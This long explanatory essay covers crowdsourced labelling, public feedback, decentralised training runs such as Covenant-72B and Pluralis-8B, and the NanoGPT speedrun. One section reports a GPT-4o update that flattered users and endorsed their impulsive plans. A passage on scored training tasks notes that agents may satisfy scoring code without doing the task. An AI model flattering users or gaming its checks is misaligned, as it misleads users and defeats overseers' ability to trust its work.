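A 3–2 vote is no more reliable than a single labeller's answer. Only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is as reliable as two people agreeing. It therefore makes sense that ImageNet collects more votes on doubtful pictures, and a project that asks five people about every item wastes effort on the easy ones.

All of this assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which they often don't. Suppose a fifth of the snake pictures are lookalikes, which each labeller gets right only 10% of the time, and that each labeller gets the rest right 85% of the time. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of five is now right on 97% of the ordinary pictures and under 1% of the lookalikes, or 78% overall instead of 84%. Hiring a thousand more labellers would raise this only to 80%,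 because most of them would mislabel the same lookalikes.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the loss as a smaller effective crowd. If *n* voters' answers have a correlation of γ, their vote share is only as steady as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. An organiser with a thousand similar volunteers should therefore look for ten people with different backgrounds before recruiting another thousand similar ones. On fine distinctions, such as those between related species, one expert may be enough. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels.

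How a project pays people can make the problem worse. Nesta cites research in which rewarding individual performance pushed people towards conformity and harmed the group's results, while rewarding collective performance preserved their differences. Workers who are paid based on whether they agree with others have a reason to guess what the others will say.

### Giving better labellers more weight

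Some labellers are better than others, and a vote can account for this if the organiser knows which ones. One way to find out is to mix in questions with known answers and see how each worker does. Another is to compare the workers' answers with each other. In *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a worker's weight is the share of past questions on which that worker agreed with the consensus, so someone who agreed on 45 out of 50 gets a weight of 0.9. The program adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total.

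In theory, the weights should rise more steeply with accuracy. If workers' errors are independent and a yes-or-no question is equally likely to go either way, the best weight for someone with accuracy *w* is the natural logarithm of *w*/(1 − *w*). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% worker can outvote five 60% workers. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

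*Cheaper and Better* (2015) warns that these weights become overconfident at the extremes. A newcomer who has answered three questions, all correctly, has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives that person infinite weight. Weights that increase linearly with accuracy avoid this problem and work about as well in practice.

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates the workers' accuracy and the correct answers together. A common version takes the majority answers as a first guess, scores each worker against them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the better workers, and repeats until little changes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the workers are spammers who answer without looking. In that case, majority voting fails no matter how many workers take part, while Dawid–Skene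 quickly finds the right answers. But the method depends on a model of how people make mistakes, and can do worse than expected if that model is wrong.

No weighting scheme can recover knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. If nine workers call the sidewinder a viper and one biologist disagrees, a method based on agreement will give the biologist less weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same limit in panels of AI models grading other models' answers. Because the models made many of the same mistakes, established aggregation methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that independent judges would have added, even with access to the correct answers. Replacing human labellers with a panel of chatbots saves money, but it may provide very few independent judgments.

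### A public model with deposits

So far the organiser has kept control of both the data and the model. In 2019 Microsoft researchers proposed giving that control to the public. They designed a small model stored on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. The model and the rules for updating it are held in a program that nobody can alter once it is on the blockchain. Anyone can run the model for free on their own device or add training data for a fee. The researchers' demonstration classified film reviews as positive or negative, and in July 2019 each update cost about 25 cents.

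The designers expected some bad data, so one version of the scheme requires a deposit with each submission. Suppose Ana and Ben each deposit $1 and submit a review. Ana labels "dull and far too long" as negative, and Ben labels "a waste of an evening" as positive. After a fixed waiting period, the program runs the current model on both reviews.

The model classifies Ana's review as negative, which matches her label. She gets her dollar back and earns a point for a good contribution. The model also classifies Ben's review as negative, which contradicts his label, so he loses his dollar and the program divides it among the people who hold points. If Ana and three others have one point each and split the dollar equally, she receives 25 cents, which just covers her fee.

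The weakness is that the data is checked against the model it is meant to improve. Suppose Ana had submitted "this film is sick", meant as praise, before the model had been trained on that use of the word. Unless other people submitted similar examples during the waiting period, she could lose her deposit even though her label was correct. The rule rewards data that confirms what the model has already learned, though the main reason to ask the public is to get new information.

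Another version of the proposal avoids this by using a separate test. A sponsor puts up a reward and commits to a set of test questions, most of which stay hidden while people submit data. Once submissions close, the sponsor reveals the questions, and contributors earn money according to how much their data improved the model's score. Those whose data made it worse lose their deposits. This method can reward a surprising but correct example, but it also gives whoever writes the test a lot of influence, and even a respected test such as ImageNet can contain many errors.

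Microsoft said the framework was mainly for small models that take little computation to update. A language model with billions of weights is far outside that range. Still, deposits and scoring on held-back data have reappeared in the decentralised training networks of the 2020s, which do most of the computing away from the blockchain.

### Volunteers teach a chatbot

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created demand for the example replies and human preferences used in post-training, but the leading laboratories kept their data private. The German non-profit LAION organised OpenAssistant to collect an open dataset of the same kind from volunteers.

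Volunteers on the OpenAssistant website could write a question, answer one as if they were the assistant, rate a message or rank several replies from best to worst. The results formed branching conversations, with alternative replies at each turn. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reported 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. That averages about twelve messages each, but the most active people wrote far more than the rest. English and Spanish made up most of the messages, and the contributors were overwhelmingly young men. Although anyone could contribute, the data mainly reflected the preferences of people who had the time and interest to stay.

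The organisers used the data to fine-tune existing open models. In their own early comparison, people preferred the volunteers' model to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 48.3% of the time. This was a remarkable result for unpaid work in early 2023, although preference in short exchanges tends to overstate ability, and other organisations had paid for the pretraining. OpenAssistant stopped collecting data later that year. The dataset is still available, but it contains no judgments of newer models' behaviour.

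A dataset collected once goes out of date, so later proposals aim for a continuing supply. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) drew on peer production, open-source software and citizen science to propose a shared pool of feedback from the users of many specialised models. People would give feedback to improve a model they used themselves, and that feedback would also add to the shared pool. This is a sensible way to motivate contributors, but it depends on small developers sharing data that the largest companies, which have many more users, treat as an asset.

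Tasks that a program can score are the scarce material for training agents. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, opened a public Environments Hub in 2025 where people can publish such tasks. A contributor supplies the task, the tools an agent may use and the code that decides whether it succeeded. These tasks suit a crowd well because people can write them separately and one good task can produce training data repeatedly. They also avoid the difficulties of voting, but only if the scoring code is correct; otherwise, an agent in training may learn to satisfy the code without doing the task. Users could also pool transcripts of their agents' work, but these can contain passwords, private files and an employer's code, so they are much riskier to publish than a ranking of two replies.

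### When people reward the wrong thing

A label can be right or wrong. A preference records only what somebody liked, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. (What an assistant ought to value is another matter again, on which the public may have a stronger claim to be heard.)

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

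The mathematics of voting explains why having millions of users did not help. If most people enjoy agreement, their errors point in the same direction, and collecting more clicks only measures the bias more precisely. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the automatic tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. It still considered the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

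Public votes also affect the reputations of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project in 2023, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a ranking that companies quote in their announcements. Voters' taste affects the ranking. In 2024 the operators found that long and heavily formatted answers won more votes, and introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for style.

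*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a more serious complaint. It reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a company tests ten versions of identical quality, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. A company can use such data to train a model specifically to appeal to the site's voters.

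The operators replied that the critique contained factual errors and that their policy on testing before release was public and open to every developer. They argued that the ranking is not unfair just because one company submits more models than its rivals. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use, though they were willing to change how the site chooses which models to show. Part of this defence is persuasive, because new votes after release gradually correct a lucky score, but those votes do not correct for a model tuned to please the voters. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best score.

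Organisers who pay people for their judgments may also receive answers written by a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, partly from records of their keystrokes, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the same group and colleagues found that asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, about halved its use. The AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to each other. Workers who consult the same chatbot repeat its mistakes, so an organiser who counts their answers as independent will be far too confident in the result.

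Labellers can also use AI openly. Volkov and colleagues examined difficult pictures that GPT-4o and their trained labellers had labelled differently. The labellers accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time and rejected it otherwise. Neither the labellers nor the model would have done as well alone. The researchers concluded that a language model now does this kind of labelling better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people who can see a model's suggestions do better than either. For routine labels, this removes much of the reason to hire a large crowd. The people worth recruiting are those with knowledge the model lacks, such as the naturalists who identify species on iNaturalist or speakers of languages with little written text.

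## Can volunteers' computers train a competitive model?

People with no specialist knowledge to offer may still own a powerful graphics card that sits idle most of the day. Volunteers have already lent such machines to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak, the project had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each volunteer's machine could work on a piece of the problem alone, but machines that train a language model together have to repeatedly synchronize one set of weights, and home internet connections are far too slow for the usual way of doing this.

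### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. At every step, each chip computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error. The chips average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. They may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times.

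At 32 bits per number, the gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters is 256 billion bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second (60 Mbps), so sending one gradient takes about 71 minutes, and the participant still has to download the average. In a data centre, the whole training step can take less than a second. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

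Ordinary training also depends on machines that rarely drop out. The chips wait for each other at every step, so a single failure stops them all. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026), a report by the company Pluralis on its own training system, cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy on spare machines. In a network of volunteers, somebody may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would hardly progress.

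### Fewer exchanges and smaller messages

The main remedy is to let the copies train separately for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. In its simplest form, a round goes like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, such as 100, without contacting anyone.
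3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends out the difference.
4. Everyone averages the differences, multiplies the average by a constant, and subtracts the result from the old weights. The next round starts from there.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00. One participant's training lowers it to 0.80 and another's lowers it to 0.90. The differences, 0.20 and 0.10, average 0.15. If the constant is 1, the next round starts from 0.85. A smaller constant of 0.65 would give about 0.90.

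DiLoCo showed that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. However, the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. Epoch AI calculated that if every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. The true penalty could be much larger or smaller, because this estimate extrapolates very far from eight participants.

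Participants can also shrink each message. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so participants often record what they left out and add it to their next update, a method called error feedback. This way, they eventually send small changes that keep recurring.

Covenant-72B, the model that outsiders trained with their own data-centre chips, combined all of these methods. Its software divided most of each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). A block therefore shrank from 131,072 bits (4,096 × 32) to 896 bits (64 × 14), a factor of 146. With this compression, the 71-minute upload would take about 29 seconds. Participants also exchanged updates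 only once every 30 steps, so each uploaded over 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training.

### Splitting the model

DiLoCo requires every volunteer to have enough memory for the whole model. An alternative is to split the model between machines, as the Petals network does to run models. Each machine holds a stage, meaning a few consecutive layers. The first stage processes a piece of text and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last stage compares the prediction with the real text and sends corrections back through the earlier stages.

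However, the machines now have to communicate during every step. In Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained this way in 2026, each token had 5,120 activations at the boundary between stages. At 32 bits per activation, a passage of 4,096 tokens would come to 671 million bits. Sending them over a 200 Mbps connection would take over three seconds, while a typical machine needed only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations.

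Pluralis reduced this traffic 100-fold by restricting what the layers could produce. To locate a fly in a room you need three coordinates, but two are enough if you know that it's on the table. Similarly, Pluralis confined the changing part of the activations to about 51 directions given to all the machines in advance. Each machine could then send 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiving machine could reconstruct the full set exactly. This restriction makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

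Splitting a model across machines gets easier in one respect as the model grows. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so a machine has more time to send its results while it works on the next batch. Avraham and colleagues therefore argue that larger models would suit their system better. But a larger model may also need more stages, which adds delays. Nobody has yet shown the advantage in a public run much larger than theirs.

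### Two runs by Prime Intellect

INTELLECT-1, an early demonstration in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Approved participants supplied up to 14 machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The machines used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about eight minutes, so they were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which a company had trained with a similar amount of computing at around the same time. On that evidence, spreading the work over the internet reduced the model's capability only modestly.

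For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect moved to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines much better because most of the work is producing answers. Participants can download the model, generate answers and send back only text, which is still useful if their copy of the model is a few updates old. More than 800 machines helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing model from Alibaba, in this way. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor.

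### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which its organisers described in March 2026, was much larger and permissionless. Reports give 17, 20, 24 or 70 participants because they count different things. In each round, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator program accepted an average of 16.9. The organisers combined at most 20 updates per round. Participants came and went, so at least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound because accounts can change hands, but one party could also have held several.

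At the minimum of eight chips each, the accepted participants used about 135 chips in an average round. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the total at about 160 in his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, which is the figure for a full round of 20 participants. Some participants contributed more than the minimum, so neither number is exact.

The participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing, with a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. A home connection would have been too slow for this exchange. Even after compression, an update to 72 billion parameters is about 16 billion bits, which takes over four minutes to upload at 60 Mbps. Downloading 20 of these updates takes more than ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The paper gives bandwidth limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, which are too low for a 70-second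 exchange unless the figures are in megabytes. Either way, the volunteers had professional servers with fast connections.

The finished Covenant model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Covenant scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four options.

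Covenant's lead on MMLU is due in large part to its data. It scored 62.5% before the last 1.3% of training, when the organisers switched to a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Covenant also had newer data and training recipes available than Llama 2 did, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that the method doesn't ruin a large model.

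The organisers also made a chat version with further training outside the network. It did better than K2-Chat, a model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster, at following instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) but worse on school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%). Clark thought people would have been pleased to use Covenant in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

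### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis used much less powerful machines. Its run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens of educational web text. 176 operators contributed 330 machines. To join, a machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a 200 Mbps connection and a short network delay. Pluralis excluded most data-centre cards to make the test harder.

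Many of the computers weren't consumer machines, though their cards may have been consumer models. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a gaming PC, and 22% of the machines used the L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis did allow. Many operators probably used professional or rented servers. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer might not have qualified, even with the right card.

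The model had seven stages, with several machines holding a copy of each. For every piece of text, a coordinating program chose one machine per stage, favouring the faster ones and skipping any that had failed. Copies of the same stage drifted apart as they trained, so every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of their weights, covering all of them every 400 steps. The cards kept working during this exchange.

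A new machine started with an out-of-date copy of the model, which could have slowed the others' training. It therefore spent 400 steps receiving averages without influencing them, then another 100 processing text without its weights affecting the average. At roughly 50 seconds a step, it took about seven hours to become a full participant. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system handled this turnover well. When many left at once, the training loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

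Volunteers offered more machines than the network could take. Pluralis admitted at most 60 outside machines at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once, typically after several hours. Admitting more volunteers would not necessarily have sped up training, because adding machines to a stage would have made averaging less reliable.

Pluralis measured efficiency by dividing the tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of all the cards. Its network processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated capacity, 63% of the figure for a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. Network delay mattered more than bandwidth. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have weaker cards. This efficiency measure leaves out the price of hardware and electricity,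 so it doesn't show whether the network was cheaper than a data centre.

The training loss ended at 2.41. Pluralis also ran a centralised comparison for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Over those steps, its loss was only slightly lower than the main run's. Because both runs used the same compression, the comparison is good evidence that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not measure any harm from the compression. Avraham and colleagues did not set out to build a state-of-the-art model, and they rely on loss rather than tests of what the model can do.

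They also acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The company's machines did several jobs that volunteers could not:

- They trained alone for the first 5,000 steps.
- They ran all of the first and last stages, and four copies of each of the five middle stages.
- They calculated every average, because an outsider who left halfway through could have spoiled it for the others.
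- They admitted new machines, saved copies of the model and monitored the run.

The earlier figure of 92% for Pluralis's share of the computing power was a dashboard reading from one moment in the run. During a stable period from step 20,000 to 30,000, the first and last stages accounted for 30% of the network's rated capacity. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were the same type as those at the ends, it supplied about 56% in total. Outsiders did a substantial part of the work by then, but they could not have continued without the company. Each outside machine held only one stage, so no volunteer had the whole model, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could assemble it.

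CrowdGPT, the newest attempt, dates from December 2026 and is much smaller. *Crowd-v1*, the project's description of its first model, describes volunteers downloading a common set of random weights and training them together. It gives the model's size as both 502 million and 658 million parameters, and its listed layer sizes add up to the larger figure. The published weights contain no knowledge of language yet, so only the plan can be evaluated.

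### How much computing the runs used

The total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, is a better basis for comparison than the number of participants. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per weight per token:

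training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Covenant-72B took an estimated 6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. For Pluralis-8B, the estimate is 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²². Pluralis measured slightly more, 3.08 × 10²², probably in part because its machines repeated some calculations to save memory. Some AI laws use the number of training operations to decide which models they cover.

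| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable servers |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Pluralis and up to 60 outside machines at a time |
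| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta |

Frontier training is done on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest data centres of late 2025, could in theory perform 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. At that speed, it could do all the arithmetic used to train Covenant-72B in about 27 minutes and Pluralis-8B in under 90 seconds.

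Companies seldom publish how much compute their largest training runs use, so it has to be estimated. In December 2025, Epoch put the largest models trained over the internet at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI had used for Grok 4. Multiplying the top of that range by a thousand gives around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier runs at that time. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch says they recently had, the largest would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, about 6,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B and more than 100,000 times that used for Pluralis-8B.

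### Could a volunteer network catch up?

Epoch's analysis gave advocates some reason for hope. Between 2020 and late 2025, the largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (Epoch estimated five and a half). Epoch also thought developers could train far larger models by combining known methods of saving bandwidth, but it doubted they could gather enough chips.

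Epoch used two existing networks to estimate how large decentralised training networks might become. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which over 100 days would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is over 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and similar to the amount used for GPT-4. The Bitcoin network had about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch concluded that decentralised networks might grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

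The comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin both make training a model on volunteers' computers look more feasible than it is. Folding@home could use weak machines and slow connections because its tasks ran independently of each other. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a language model, and people bought them because mining pays, whereas giving away a model does not.

The 2026 runs have fallen well short of 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing as Consilience, and is within the range Epoch gave for 2025. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by now, about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B used. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, the record grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralised training would keep pace with the frontier but not catch up. Epoch's doubts about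 catching up have so far been more accurate than the growth rate it started from, though two runs are too few to establish a trend and one well-funded project could change it.

Epoch may also have overestimated the existing networks. It estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, enough to finish the model in about six days. At 21 minutes each, the run's 6,190 rounds would have taken three months, so the network's real output was no more than about a fifteenth of Epoch's figure.

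Advocates reply that new technologies often look marginal before they succeed. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, compares decentralised training with the personal computer, which IBM's mainframe business underestimated. It argues that a network can use devices people have already paid for, in places where electricity is cheap, without building anything. This is an advantage if the devices would otherwise sit idle.

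But the article overstates what has happened so far. It says Pluralis-8B ran on thousands of graphics cards, but the report lists 330 outside machines over the whole run and about 60 at once. It also says both of the year's large runs took place entirely outside corporate data centres, but Pluralis hosted some of the machines in its run, and Covenant's participants needed data-centre chips. Personal computers spread because they were useful on their own, whereas a card in a training network is useful only if many others stay connected.

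Clark could imagine distributed networks producing many of the smaller models that run on people's own devices, while companies keep the largest ones in the cloud. Pluralis-8B is already about the right size to run on a personal device. But to succeed there, a volunteers' model would have to be better than the small models that companies give away.

### Who makes the best open-weight models

Those free models are much closer to the frontier than anything trained over the internet. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The difference was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

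The delay depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months. Covenant-72B, by contrast, was nearly three years behind, because in 2026 it matched Llama 2, a 2023 model that was not the most capable even when it came out.

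Most of the companies that build the best open-weight models are Chinese. They include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch's cybersecurity comparison. The short delay is evidence that companies can follow each other quickly and that some choose to publish the result, but not that a crowd of volunteers can do the same.

Volunteer networks can still build on what the companies publish. Nous Research organised Consilience and called it the largest distributed pretraining run ever, but then changed direction. It announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its network would run smaller experiments to find a better training recipe, and would further train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A network with a few hundred chips can improve a model of that size far faster than it could train one from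 scratch.

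## Can an open crowd improve how models are trained?

A better training method has the same effect as extra hardware. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach a given quality, a project with 100 chips can match one with 200 that uses the old method. Finding such methods takes ideas and many small experiments, and people can run many of the experiments on a single rented chip. The best evidence on whether an open crowd can find them comes from a public race to train one small language model.

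### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024, a program by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) invited anyone to beat that time. Contestants may change the model's design and almost everything about how it learns, but they must use the same chips and text and reach a validation loss of 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (e⁻³·²⁸ ≈ 0.038).

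Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, partly because each starts from different random weights. A contestant therefore has to submit enough runs to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, with less than a 1% chance of doing so well by luck. djdumpling (2026), one of three Yale University students who entered in May 2026, reported ten runs with an average loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Its standard error was about 0.00105/√10 ≈ 0.00033, so the reported average was about four standard errors below the limit. A program whose true average was 3.28 would do that well only about 0.14% of the time.

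Running times also differ between machines, so contestants re-run the previous record on their own machine and claim only the time they saved relative to that run. In an example from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the contestant's machine. The new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine, which was 0.52 seconds faster, so the official record became 85.58 seconds.

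In an earlier analysis, METR used an AI coding agent to help classify every record up to March 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques that contributors imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques they adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and techniques they invented contributed a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speedup.

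Fairly simple ideas produced most of the speedup. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21, and deeper ones for a factor of about 1.5. One contributor cut training time by 30%, mainly by switching to a newly released software component. Contributors had to invent more once they had used up the published techniques. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared outside the project's own code. From record 19 onwards, training time fell by 57% although no single change contributed more than 8%, which fits Hanson's claim that progress comes mostly from small improvements.

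The most important invention from the hobbyists' race was Muon, an optimizer, the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. A model's weights form large tables, and an ordinary update may change a table a lot in a few directions and very little in others. Muon evens out these changes. If an update had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, evening them out exactly would make them all 1. That calculation is too slow to do at every step, so Muon uses a quick approximation that brings them to between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan estimated that Muon was about 1.5 times as efficient with training text as Adam, the usual optimizer, and added less than 2% to the running time. Companies later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models near the frontier.

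A few people produced most of the gains. METR counted 38 contributors and 82 records by April 2026, and found that the top ten people accounted for 90% of the speedup. A laboratory could have hired ten such people, but it would have had to identify them first. METR estimated the total effort at about 1,650 hours of skilled work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours. These figures are rough because they rest on an AI model's reading of the code and two contributors' recollections. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing.

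METR gives four reasons to be cautious about using the speedrun to judge AI agents, and most of them apply to human crowds too. An agent may have read the winning ideas during its own training. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, one wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". The public record also leaves out failures. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes to save 0.6 seconds, and most made things worse. A trick that helps a tiny model may not help one a thousand times larger. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, and it is unclear to what extent faster progress in pretraining would speed up the rest.

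### A contest with a thousand entrants

OpenAI ran a larger contest, Parameter Golf, in 2026, partly to find talented people. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that predicted held-back text as well as possible. The weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. The cloud company Runpod contributed $1 million worth of computing. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, a new leader had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 and show that the improvement was unlikely to be luck. OpenAI re-ran every record-setting submission.

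Because space was tight, several of the best entries used better ways to store weights in fewer bits. Others changed how text was represented for the model. One contestant turned capital letters into separate markers, so the model did not have to learn the capitalized and lowercase forms of a word separately. Another contestant reused layers, which makes a model deeper without making the file bigger. Some strong contestants added little that was new, but worked out which earlier improvements mattered and combined them well.

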